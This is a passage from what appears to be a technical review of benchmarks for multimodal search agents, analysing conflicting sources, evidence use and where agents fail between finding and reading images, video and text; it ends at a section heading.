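To interpret the seven failures, we would also need to know how many of the 50 questions had evidence in each role. If 32 of them used non-text evidence only as the answer, we would expect about seven of the 11 failures to be of that kind by chance. The finding is still plausible, because the second step of a question with a non-text answer usually involves reading an image or video, while the second step after an intermediate image is often a text search. But across all of MERRIN, accuracy was nearly the same for the two roles.

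### Checking that a model used the evidence

A correct final answer doesn't show that the agent followed the intended steps. Researchers can check the steps too, as MM-BrowseComp does with checklists. A judge model marks which checklist items the agent completed, and strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent completed every item.

*RACE* tested an agent using Qwen3.5-27B on the 224 questions in MM-BrowseComp. The agent answered 31.3% correctly, but its strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers with no missing steps, was 21.9%. It therefore missed at least one step on 9.4% of the questions (about 21) that it still answered correctly, which is 30% of its correct answers. After the agent was trained on questions that RACE produced, its accuracy rose to 33.5% and its strict accuracy to 24.1%. Correct answers with missing steps stayed at 9.4% of all questions, so the improvement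 does not seem to come from more guesses or shortcuts.

Strict accuracy can be too low. An agent that finds the builder's name on the boatyard's website has found good evidence, but it will fail a checklist that includes reading the number in the video. The judge may also miss a step that the agent completed without describing it. Strict accuracy can also be too high, because an agent may open the right image, misread it and guess the answer correctly, and the judge may still mark the step as complete.

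More detailed annotations make it easier to find where an agent went wrong. *MC-Search* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) annotates each of its 3,333 questions, which average 3.7 steps, with sub-questions, the modality to search, supporting facts and intermediate answers. These annotations make it possible to score an agent's planning and searching at each step as well as its final answer. In its tests, agents searched too much on some questions and too little on others, and sometimes planned to search the wrong modality.

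*WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check in Vistarget-Bench, a benchmark of 150 questions. The agent must give its answer and identify the image that supports it, and the researchers compare that image with the one they intended. If the image is right but the answer is wrong, the agent probably misread the image. A wrong image suggests that the search failed. This check works best when the image contains the answer. If the image is needed only halfway through the question, that step would need a similar check.

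None of these records proves that the evidence influenced the answer, because an agent can open an image and then answer from memory. To test this, researchers can change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. The RACE evaluation did so by replacing the results of the trained agent's image searches with a text placeholder. The agent could still call the same tools the same number of times, and its web searches, web pages, cropping tool and original input images did not change.

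| Benchmark | Nothing hidden | Image search hidden | Text-to-image search hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisBrowse-Bench | 51.5% | 43.8% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| MMSearch-Plus | 40.2% | 35.7% | 36.1% | 35.2% |

On VisBrowse-Bench, hiding both kinds of search results lowered accuracy by 15.4 points, or about 26 of the 169 questions. The agent's answers to these questions evidently depended on what the searches returned, not just on having searched. Hiding the two kinds separately lowered accuracy by 7.7 and 14.8 points, which add up to more than 15.4. This suggests that some questions needed both kinds, since such a question fails when either is missing.

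The agent still got 36.1% right with both kinds of results hidden. These answers did not all come from shortcuts, because the agent still had its input images and could open web pages. Some of the lost accuracy may also be due to the placeholders confusing the agent or making it waste its remaining searches. Replacing the correct image with a similar one that supports a different answer would be a more precise test. If the last photograph of the keeper's boat showed a green hull instead of a red one, an agent that used the photograph should change its answer to green. Researchers could also change the number on the bow from 58 to that of another boat in the register and check whether the agent then names that boat's builder.

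## Sources that conflict or distract

An agent looking for the number on Tom Hale's boat might find a video of the boat that shows 58 on the bow but has a caption giving the number as 53. It could also find a clip that ends too early, or a video of another island's ferry. A good response to one of these problems would be a mistake with another, though papers often describe them all as noise.

| Condition | Example | What a careful person would do |
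|---|---|---|
| Two sources contradict each other | The video shows 58 and its caption gives 53 | Work out which has better support, or report the disagreement |
| A source contradicts what the model learned in training | The model remembers 53 from an old article, and the video shows 58 | Usually follow the source, if it seems reliable |
| A source is incomplete | The clip ends before the bow comes into view | Look for a longer recording |
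| A source is irrelevant | The video shows another island's ferry | Ignore it |

Wang and colleagues designed MERRIN to include conflicting, incomplete and misleading sources, but a wrong answer doesn't show which of these an agent encountered. In one of their examples, an agent opens a summary of a lecture instead of the full recording and then makes up a detail. The summary is incomplete, but it doesn't contradict anything.

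Sources can conflict within a modality, as when two articles give different numbers for the same boat, or across modalities, as when a caption gives the number as 53 but the video shows 58 on the bow. A model can compare two printed numbers directly. To detect the conflict between the caption and the video, it first has to read the number on the bow, and it will miss the conflict if it misreads 58 as 53.

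### What makes an answer correct

If the question is what number was on the boat, the reference answer should be 58. The video shows the bow, whereas the person who wrote the caption may have relied on memory. The register of fishing boats also rules out 53, because that boat sank years before Hale left the island.

For other questions, the caption may be more reliable than the video. If the question were what year Hale left, the video's date stamp might be wrong because the camera's owner never set the clock, and the caption could well be right. If the bow were too blurred to tell a 3 from an 8 and there were no register, the best answer would be that the evidence doesn't settle the number. A benchmark that allows only one short answer has to leave out questions like that.

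A model that follows the caption isn't necessarily biased towards text. Suppose captions like this one are right 80% of the time, the model reads boat numbers correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the model's reading is right 69% of the time (0.18 out of 0.26). If the model reads only 60% of boat numbers correctly, that falls to 27% (0.12 out of 0.44), and the model would do better to trust the caption.

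Researchers also give credit for different responses to the same disagreement. Under MERRIN's rules, "58" would be correct and "the sources disagree" would be wrong. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, give credit only for reporting the disagreement, so a model that answered "58" without mentioning the caption would fail.

### Planted and natural conflicts

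Researchers can create a conflict by changing only one source. They then know which source is false, and they can ask the model the same question with and without the change. If the answer differs, the altered source is very likely the reason.

Planted conflicts may not resemble real ones. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write false versions of true descriptions, and they acknowledge that this leaves a gap between their benchmark and naturally occurring conflicts. A real error may come from an outdated page or a mislabelled photograph, and other websites may have copied it.

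Wang and colleagues told MERRIN's question writers not to plant conflicts. They label a question as a conflict question if a real search engine returns evidence for it that disagrees across modalities. These conflicts are closer to what users encounter, but the questions have no matching versions without the conflict. Agents also choose their own search terms, so they may never see the conflicting sources that the question's writer found.

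Text-only benchmarks involve a similar choice. SealQA relies on open web search to bring up conflicting pages, while RAMDocs tests models on conflicting documents without an open search.

### Whether models notice a conflict

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan tested whether conflicts are harder to notice across modalities than within one. They took 500 photographs with questions from VQA v2. For each photograph, GPT-4o wrote one description that agreed with it on the point the question was about and one that contradicted it. DALL-E 3, an image generator, then made a picture from the contradicting description. The researchers could then present much the same disagreement as two texts, as two pictures, or as a photograph and a text.

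In one study, models detected 90% of conflicts within a modality but as few as 3% of conflicts across modalities. These two figures probably don't describe the same model, because the largest reported drop between text and images is 65%. But all the models tested with images (GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian) did much worse across modalities. Telling the models to report any conflict improved detection but didn't close the gap.

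Models detected conflicts between two pictures about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so poor vision doesn't seem to be why they miss conflicts between a picture and a text. Similarly, in a parallel experiment with invented news reports, models detected contradictions between two English or two Chinese reports up to five times as often as contradictions between an English report and a Chinese one. Part of the gap may come from how models answer, though. A model that describes two pictures in turn will reveal a difference between them even without checking for one, but with a photograph and a text it can answer from one and never mention the other.

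The researchers' own explanation concerns attention, the set of weights with which a model combines earlier parts of its input as it produces each word. They found that text contributed more than images in LLaVA-NeXT. To test whether this caused the failures, they increased the weight w of every piece of the neglected input by the same factor and rescaled all the weights to add up to one:

new weight ∝ w × e^ε

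For example, ε = 0.7 would roughly double the weight of each piece of the image relative to the text. The change raised detection of conflicts between text and images by 18 percentage points, so the imbalance seems to cause some of the failures.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, put the false information in the question. For example, one picture shows a dog surfing, and the question is what colour the ball is, although there is no ball. They made 20,000 items in which the question gets an object, an attribute or a relationship wrong. Most of the models they tested failed to recognise the conflict and tended to make up an answer. In a sense these models followed the text over the image, but the text was a question rather than a source. People rarely ask about things that aren't there, so a model has some reason to accept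 the premise.

Sound and picture can disagree too. *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on two tasks of 250 items each. As the names suggest, Audio-reference Visual Hallucination tests whether a sound makes a model report seeing something that isn't there, and Visual-reference Audio Hallucination tests whether a picture makes it report a sound that isn't there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

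| | Misleading sound | Misleading picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 64.8 |
| Ola | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 44.8 | 70.0 |

Of the 28 models, 19 did worse when the picture was misleading, which suggests that most of them rely on pictures more than on sound. People did slightly better on those items, so the items don't seem to be harder in themselves. Nine models showed the opposite pattern, but Ola is the only capable one among them. The other eight scored below 60% on at least one task, and random guessing would get about half the answers right.

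### Which source models follow

In MMKC-Bench, Jia and colleagues first asked each model a question without evidence, to record its own answer. They then asked again with a picture and a false description. Some descriptions misidentify what is in the picture, for example by calling the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower. Others give a false fact, such as the wrong birth year for Elon Musk, or a false meaning for a gesture or symbol. The benchmark covers 1,573 pieces of knowledge. The table shows how often three models kept their own answer or followed the false description when the questions had no answer options.

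| Model | Identity: kept | Identity: followed | Facts: kept | Facts: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66% | 20% | 26% | 62% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60% | 19% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 2% | 36% | 47% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that models favour what they learned in training over external evidence. The identity questions don't clearly support this, because the picture, which still shows the Empire State Building, is external evidence too. The models may have trusted it over the description. On factual questions whose answers the picture doesn't show, such as Musk's birth year, all three models followed the false description more often than they kept their own answer. With multiple-choice options, they kept their own answer slightly more often, so the preference also depends on the format.

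In another condition, the researchers supplied two false descriptions that contradicted both each other and the model's memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave one of the false answers to 50% of all the questions without options, up from 40% with a single false description. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied more on the evidence, because either of two false answers now counted.

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, separated the form of a source from its content by supplying written passages either as ordinary text or as an image of the text. In one experiment, they gave 13 models two passages that contradicted each other and the model's memory, one in each form. They also swapped which passage appeared in which form, so that a more convincing passage would not favour either. They measured each model's preference as

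G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

where I is how often the model consistently gave the answer in the image and T is how often it consistently gave the answer in the text. A G of 50 means that it followed the image three times as often as the text, and a negative G means that it preferred the text. These are some of the results on ConflictQA, one of the two datasets:

| Model | Image first | Text first |
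|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | −19 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38 | 79 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | 59 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 |

Reversing the order of the passages changed the preferred form for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on the other dataset, NQ-Swap. Lee and colleagues call the preference essentially arbitrary, but in 12 of these 14 reversals the model favoured whichever passage came last. If an experiment always put the image after the text, a preference for the later source could therefore look like a preference for images.

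Some models did have a stable preference. On both datasets and in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image and the LLaVA models favoured the text. But Claude's preference shrank to between 4 and 19 on NQ-Swap, where the two passages are identical except for the answer.

The way software prepares an image can matter as much as the model. In a test with a single passage, Qwen2.5-VL was somewhat more likely to follow the passage when it was shown as an image than when it was given as text, with a G of about 10. When Lee and colleagues divided and resized the images the way LLaVA does, Qwen2.5-VL's G fell to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. All their images were pictures of text, so these results may not apply to photographs or sound.

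### Irrelevant sound and video

Irrelevant material can lower accuracy without contradicting anything. *OmniGUI* (Henry, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people carrying out 709 tasks on Android phones and asks models to predict each action, such as a tap on a particular button. Some of the tasks, totalling 916 steps, need only the current screenshot and a list of earlier actions, so the phone's sound and the video of the screen are irrelevant. The table shows how often the models got those steps exactly right.

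| Model | Screenshot only | With video | With sound | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 41.7% | 37.2% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 38.5% | 34.9% | 39.3% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 70.9% | 67.7% | 69.0% |

Background sound and video together lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by nine points, and each also lowered it alone. (Henry and colleagues' discussion gives the combined drop as 49.9% to 40.8%, which is about the same size but doesn't match their table.) Only the video lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the three, hardly changed.

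The background material didn't make the models worse at choosing what kind of action to take. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right kind 72.1% of the time with the screenshot alone and 73.9% with all the background material added, so its additional mistakes must have been in the details, such as where to tap. Video frames from earlier moments might confuse a model about where a button is now, but that wouldn't explain why sound alone had an even larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

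Irrelevant passages of text can also distract a model from a useful one. For each of 170 questions, Lee and colleagues placed one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones. When they turned only the useful passage into an image and put it in the middle, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.59 points higher on a standard measure of overlap with the reference answers. But the passage may just have stood out because it was the only image among the ten sources.

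### Whether conflict itself makes questions harder

Questions with conflicting sources may be hard for other reasons, such as evidence that is rare or difficult to see. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,690 questions about product listings and other online material with planted contradictions, such as a luxury logo next to a suspiciously low price. The best of 13 models, GPT-4.1, averaged 76.8%. The researchers report a human average of 95.2%, but the 15 task scores they list for people average 91.9%.

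Tian and colleagues report that accuracy consistently declines from simple perception to reasoning about conflicts, citing GPT-4.1's fall from 85.3% on one task to 75.7% on another. But GPT-4.1 averaged almost the same on the six tasks that test a single skill (77.1%) as on the nine that combine several (76.6%), and InternVL3-78B did better on the nine (72.8%) than on the six (69.6%).

The researchers also compared pairs of tasks in which the second requires an extra skill. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 73.8% when models also had to apply rules, which is part of detecting contradictions. But it fell slightly more, from 81.2% to 64.4%, when they had to judge whether a number was plausible. These comparisons don't show that conflict is what makes the hardest tasks difficult for models.

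A contradiction can make an error easier to find. For *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) planted errors in web pages, slides and posters to make 534 items, then asked six models to find them. OpenAI's o1 found 51.4% and GPT-4o 33.1%, while the four open models each found less than 18%. o1 had proposed the errors, which may have helped it. Models did best when two parts of a page contradicted each other and worst when the error involved only one part.

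Accuracy was also lower on more crowded pages. o1 found 59.2% of the errors in slides, charts and other office material, which averaged about nine elements, and 47.9% of those in web pages, which averaged about 39. The task was the same, so much of the difficulty probably comes from finding a small detail among many others.

The best evidence that conflict itself affects answers comes from experiments that keep the question the same. In MMKC-Bench, models changed many of their answers when false descriptions were added. Only the description was new, so rarer or finer evidence can't explain the change. To measure how much harder a conflict makes a question, researchers need to compare accuracy with the false source to accuracy with no added source. Suppose a model reads the number on Hale's boat correctly 60% of the time with no caption, 95% with a caption that gives the correct number, 58,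 and 45% with a caption that gives the wrong number, 53. The false caption lowers accuracy by 15 points. The gap between the two captions is 50 points, but 35 of those come from the correct caption giving the answer away.

A conflicting caption probably also lowers accuracy more when the visual evidence is unclear. A model may answer from the caption if the number on the bow is small and blurred, but is less likely to if the number is large and sharp. Researchers could test this by pairing each version of the caption with both a clear video and a blurred one.

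When conflicts occur naturally, it is harder to separate their effect from other sources of difficulty. People tend to correct mistakes about well-known subjects, so the disagreements that remain online may mostly concern obscure subjects, which would be difficult for models anyway. MERRIN's best agent did about as well on questions that involve only a conflict as on those that involve only multiple steps. But these are different questions, and no versions of them exist without the conflict or the extra steps, so we can't tell how much difficulty either one adds.

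## Whether failures come from choosing, finding or reading the evidence

Conflicting sources are only one reason why an agent might give the wrong number for Tom Hale's boat. It can go wrong at any of four stages:

- **Choosing:** it reads newspaper articles about Hale and never looks for a video or photograph.
- **Finding:** it looks for a video but opens one of another island's ferry.
- **Reading:** it opens the right video and reads 58 as 53.
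- **Combining:** it reads everything correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. If the question were how old the boat was when Hale left, the agent might get both years right and subtract them wrongly.

Wang and colleagues use the term "reasoning error" for mistakes in both reading and combining evidence. In their example, an agent opens the right recording of a lecture but takes the third equation instead of the first, which most people would call a misreading. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search for evidence in research papers, uses the term only for failures where the agent found the evidence and read it correctly.

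An agent can also go wrong between reading one source and searching for the next. *GroundedVDR* (2026), whose questions start from a video and then require searching the web, describes agents that correctly identify an object in the video but then search for the wrong artist. Their later steps may all be sensible, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### Evidence out of reach

Some agents fail because they cannot open the evidence. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MERRIN, six models averaged 17.3% without search, 23.1% with their built-in search tools, and 33.7% in a harness with tools for all modalities.

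Built-in search could not process video, so the researchers gave four Gemini models a video tool as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Built-in search | With video tool added | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7 | 36.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8 | 35.6 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20.6 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.0 | 37.5 | 40.1 |

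Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7 points from the video tool, although the scores in the table give 5.4. The full harness added 7.3 points for the same models, so access to video could account for most of its advantage. Without the tool, the models couldn't open videos, which explains part of their apparent difficulty with them.

Three of the four models still did better in the full harness. Wang and colleagues explain that models using built-in search sometimes didn't call the video tool, and that Google Search sometimes returned irrelevant videos. The harness has a separate tool for finding videos.

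The two GPT models gained much more from the harness, with their average score rising from 14.1% to 31.5%. Gemini 3 Flash reads both web pages and videos for every model in this harness, so some of that gain may come from Gemini's reading.

To separate the benefit of having access to images from that of inspecting them closely, Wu and colleagues ran three models on the 204 tasks in VisSearch-Bench with text search only, with written descriptions of the images the agent found, and with the images themselves. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 25 tasks with text only, 39 with descriptions and 46 with images. Qwen3.5-397B solved 17, 30 and 32. For both models, general descriptions were enough to produce most of the improvement over text search.

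DeepSeek solved 20 tasks only when it saw the images and 13 only when it read descriptions of them. Wu and colleagues suggest that descriptions leave out details but make it easier to keep track of many images. Each system attempted each task only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

### A preference for text

Agents that can open images and videos may still not look for them. Text made up 87.7% of the evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved for MERRIN, but only 31.4% of the gold sources, which are those the question writers recorded as sufficient. Images made up 6.8% of the retrieved evidence and 35.9% of the gold sources, while video and audio made up 5.5% and 28.8%.

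This comparison exaggerates the agent's preference for text because the gold sources leave out everything a person would read while looking for them. An agent that reads five articles to learn where to look, then watches the right video, has chosen sensibly, but 83% of its sources are text. Students who answered a sample of the questions are a better comparison. Of the resources they used, 53.2% were text, 28.2% were videos and 18.5% were images. The agent still preferred text much more strongly than the students did.

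Training can reduce this preference. *ModalSearcher* reports how an agent using Qwen3-VL-8B searched on 200 questions that required new visual evidence, before and after training. Before training, the agent searched for images on 37.9% of the questions and looked for 19.1% of the 235 images in the reference solutions. After training, it searched for images on 93.4% of the questions and looked for 73.6% of those 235 images.

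Accuracy on these questions rose from 15.5% to 37.4%, but the trained agent still failed most of them. An agent that looks for an image may not find it, or may misread it.

The harm from preferring text also depends on what text is available. Hou and colleagues removed image search from three agents. On questions about a fixed collection of entities, accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points, and two of the agents did worse than they had with no tools. On open-web questions, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. The researchers suggest that text on the open web can partly replace the images.

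### Supplying the right sources

To separate problems with searching from problems with reading, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro progressively more help. They first added the web addresses of the gold sources to every set of search results. Next, they turned off web search and supplied only the gold sources, which the model could still open with its tools. Finally, they put the videos, images and web pages directly into the model's input and removed the tools. They ran each version three times.

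| Setting | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 40.1% | 2.8 |
| Gold sources added to search results | 43.4% | 3.8 |
| Gold sources only, with tools | 45.5% | 2.3 |
| Gold sources in the input, without tools | 47.7% | 2.0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain from turning off web search to the removal of distractors. They attribute the final 2.2-point gain to agents that rely on titles or short extracts instead of opening the sources they have.

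The individual gains are too small to support these explanations. With three runs in each setting, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring settings is about two to three points, roughly the size of the gains. The total gain of 7.6 points, or about 12 more correct answers on 162 questions, is nearly four times its standard error, so supplying the sources very probably helped.

In the last setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro also receives the videos and images directly instead of through Gemini 3 Flash's reports, which may explain some of the improvement. But without tools it cannot go back to a video with a more specific question. Wang and colleagues call 7.6 an upper bound on the points lost to poor searching, but the true loss could be larger if removing the tools lowered the model's score.

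They conclude that reasoning is the more pressing problem, because the model still got 52.3% of the questions wrong when it had the right sources. The experiment does suggest that most of the failures would remain even with perfect search. But "reasoning" here covers everything the model does once it has the sources, so it includes miscounting objects, missing a moment in a long video and misreading a chart. A model that reasons well but perceives poorly would produce the same result. Any wrong reference answers would also count as reasoning failures.

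Better searching also raises accuracy more when the model reads well. Suppose an agent finds the right source for 80% of questions and reads it correctly half the time. Its accuracy is 40%, and perfect searching would add 10 points. If it read 90% of sources correctly, its accuracy would be 72%, and perfect searching would add 18 points. The 7.6-point gain is therefore specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a newer model that reads better might gain more from the same help.

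### How people did

Five undergraduates tried a random sample of 50 MERRIN questions using ordinary web search and no AI tools. They got 71.4% right and averaged 2.9 searches per question, while the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro got 40.1% right and averaged 9.1 searches. Both took about four minutes per question.

The students' score fits 35 correct answers out of 49, so one question seems to be missing. The agent's score fits 65 out of all 162 questions, so the two scores cover different sets of questions. But the sample was random, and the 95% confidence interval for the students, about 58% to 82%, is well above the agent's score.

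Wang and colleagues sorted the students' mistakes into wrong counts (43%), wrong details from the right source (29%), partial or imprecise answers (14%) and other mistakes (14%). A typical wrong count was off by one album cover or one second of video. On the project's website, Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in extracting precise information rather than in finding the source.

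These percentages correspond to six, four, two and two mistakes if the analysis covers all 14 failures, but they also fit three, two, one and one if it covers only seven. It may cover fewer than 14 because the students could write "Unanswerable" when they found nothing, and the analysis includes only cases where they "provided an incorrect answer". If half of the 14 failures were unanswered questions, failing to find a source would be as common as all the other problems combined. Even 14 mistakes are too few to show much about which kind is most common.

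Counting is also difficult for agents. *AgentVidBench* (2026) sorts mistakes on multi-step questions about videos. For two systems that actively looked for evidence, counting errors were the most common mistake, at about 30 per 100 questions. Models that answered in a single pass mostly failed by asserting things they hadn't checked.

Wang and colleagues also report that the students chose sources much more precisely than the agent, with gold sources making up 38.1% of the students' sources and 1.8% of the agent's. But the two figures seem to measure different things. The students listed only the sources they opened, while the agent's figure apparently counts every search result. The agent came across 61.4% of the gold sources, or about 1.2 per question, among an average of 63.6 web addresses, which works out to 1.9%, close to the reported figure. It opened 3.5 pages per question, and if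 these included all the gold sources it came across, its precision would be about 35%.

The comparison of how people and agents use extra time has a similar problem. If answers that took more than five minutes count as wrong, the students' accuracy falls by 12.2 points and the agent's by 6.1. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people use additional time better. But the drop only measures how many correct answers took more than five minutes. To compare how well they used the time, we would also need to know how many questions each spent more than five minutes on.

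### Searching too much or too little

Some agents leave questions unanswered because they don't stop searching. Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent for long investigations, timed out on 33.1% of MERRIN's questions after up to 15 minutes. Its overall accuracy was 33.3%, so if time-outs counted as wrong, it correctly answered about half of the questions it finished. Those questions were probably easier on average, but its score reflects a failure to stop as well as a failure to find or read evidence.

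With built-in search, the two Gemini Pro models exceeded Google's limit on tool calls for an average of 12.7% of questions and returned nothing. This happened on 3.1% of questions for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are more prone to excessive searching. But the set-up also matters, since the Pro models made fewer than nine searches per question in the researchers' own harness. They also scored about 11 points higher there than with built-in search, partly because they could use videos.

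Other models searched too little. Qwen3-4B made 1.7 searches and opened 0.2 pages per question, and its accuracy with search was almost the same as without it (10.5% and 10.3%). Wang and colleagues found that the Qwen models tended to stop early after irrelevant evidence distracted them.

The number of searches is a poor guide to how well an agent is doing. Difficult questions lead to longer searches, so failures after many searches don't show that the searching caused them. Repetition is a clearer sign of trouble. Before training, 70.8% of the ModalSearcher agent's image searches repeated an earlier attempt to find the same thing. Training reduced this to 51.6%.

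Newer agents can benefit from very long searches. *VGR-Searcher* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on BrowseComp-V³. The model averaged 85.5 tool calls per question and got 63.3% right, compared with 14.0% without tools and under 40% for the best models in February. MERRIN's results come from older models, so its findings about excessive searching may not apply to current ones.

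Guo and colleagues found that the agent they were training often used up its context, the amount of material a model can take in at once, before answering. They doubled the limit and reserved the last part for the answer. Without such a reserve, an agent could find and read the right evidence and still get no credit.

### Retrieval from a fixed collection

MultiHaystack gives a different picture of where failures come from. Each question depends on one item in a collection of 46,260 images, videos and documents. A separate program, called a retriever, compares the question with every item and ranks the items by how closely they match. The model receives only the top five.

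Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a retriever called E5-V, which searched either the whole collection or only items in the right modality. They also tested GPT-5 with the right item supplied directly and with no evidence.

| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 4.3% |
| Top five items from the whole collection | 51.4% |
| Top five items in the right modality | 59.8% |
| The right item | 80.9% |

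These results give a rough estimate of the points lost at each stage. Restricting the search to the right modality added 8.4 points, and supplying the right item added another 21.0. The remaining 19.1 points were lost on questions that GPT-5 got wrong even with the right item, because it misread the evidence, drew the wrong conclusion or was marked against a faulty reference answer.

Choosing the modality mattered most for videos. E5-V placed the right video in its top five for 61.0% of video questions when it searched everything, and for 83.8% when it searched only videos. For documents, the figures were 75.1% and 76.1%. Searching one modality also means searching fewer items, but Xu and colleagues found with another retriever that mixed collections were harder to search even when the total number of items was the same.

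Failure to find the right item explains nearly all of the gap between 80.9% and 51.4%. E5-V found it for 66.0% of the questions. If GPT-5 answered 80.9% of those correctly and 4.3% of the rest, it would score about 55%, slightly above the actual 51.4%. The extra items may account for the difference. Rewriting the questions before searching raised the share of items found only to 68.8%, so poor wording doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

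Supplying the right evidence added 29.4 points on MultiHaystack but only 7.6 on MERRIN. One reason is how the benchmarks were made. GPT-4o wrote MultiHaystack's questions from images of the items, so a model can probably read most of the answers. MERRIN's writers dropped questions that ChatGPT consistently got right.

An agent on the open web also has more ways to recover from a bad search. It can try different words, find another source with the same fact or answer from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24.7% of MERRIN's questions without searching, whereas GPT-5 could answer almost none of MultiHaystack's. Neither result shows whether finding or reading evidence is generally harder for models.

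### Sorting wrong answers by stage

Researchers can also inspect wrong answers and record which step failed. The results again depend on the task. *PlaylistEval* (2026) analyzes 100 mistakes by models that judged video recordings lasting a day or more. In 61% of cases, the retriever never found the deciding evidence. In another 15%, it found the right 30-second segment, but none of the frames sampled from that segment showed the necessary moment. Only 6% came from misreading a legible frame.

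Misreading was much more common in *Omni-Decision* (2026), which tests an agent that combines supplied media with web searches. Of the agent's 67 wrong answers, 27 came from missing something in the media, such as small text or a quick action, and 22 from failing to find the right outside fact. The agent already had the media, so it had less evidence to find.

Both *Omni-Decision* and *EpiBench* attribute each wrong answer to its earliest important mistake. As with the two-step questions in MERRIN, this makes later stages look easier than they are, because fewer attempts reach them.

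Hou and colleagues avoid this problem in InterLV-Search by checking separately whether an agent found the right picture. On the benchmark's 975 easiest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the right picture among its final search results 46.4% of the time. When it had the picture, it answered 59.5% of the questions correctly. The questions it missed despite having the picture account for about 35% of its wrong answers.

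Looking only at wrong answers also misses the steps that agents skip when they answer correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 76.0% of the questions in *GroundedVDR* correctly but recovered an average of only 32.0% of the facts it was supposed to find on the web.

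## Comparing difficulty across mixes of modalities

Many benchmark papers conclude that questions combining several modalities are harder than the rest. To check this claim, we need to know what "harder" means and whether the groups of questions differ in anything besides their modalities.

### Three meanings of difficulty

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that get it wrong. If eight out of ten models misread the number on a boat, the item has a difficulty of 80%. This figure depends on which models are tested. If ten newer models all read the number correctly, the same item would have a difficulty of zero.

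Item response models try to separate the difficulty of an item from the ability of whoever attempts it. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a test-taker one point above the difficulty has a 73% chance. Software estimates these values together from a table of right and wrong answers.

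The difficulty parameter and the failure rate can rank two items in opposite orders. Suppose every model has an ability of 0. About 12% of them succeed on an item with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2, and about 35% succeed on an item with b = 2 and a = 0.3. More models fail the first item, but its difficulty parameter is lower because a model needs less ability to have a 50% chance of success on it.

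Researchers can also measure difficulty by how long people take or how often they make mistakes, but these two measures can disagree too. Finding an obscure video takes a long time, but the answer may be clear once it is found. Counting can take only seconds, yet miscounting was a common mistake among the students who tried MERRIN.

Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for models. *UNO-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and models on questions that combine sound with images or video. People got 74.3% of the perception questions and 81.3% of the reasoning questions right. Qwen3-Omni did better on perception (49.0%) than on reasoning (37.4%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both (72.1% and 70.4%). The human participants said they sometimes missed details in the videos and recordings.

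School exams provide a larger set of human results. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. The exam's organisers estimate each question's difficulty from students' answers. The highest rank correlation between a model's ratings and these estimates was only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

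In mathematics, questions with diagrams or tables were easier for students than those without, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the models rated the two groups as equally hard. In natural sciences, questions with visuals were harder for students, and the models overestimated the difference. The models rated written transcriptions and didn't try to answer the questions, so their ratings show only that they are poor judges of difficulty for people. The students' results show that questions with visuals can be either easier or harder than those without.

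### MERRIN's results by role and type

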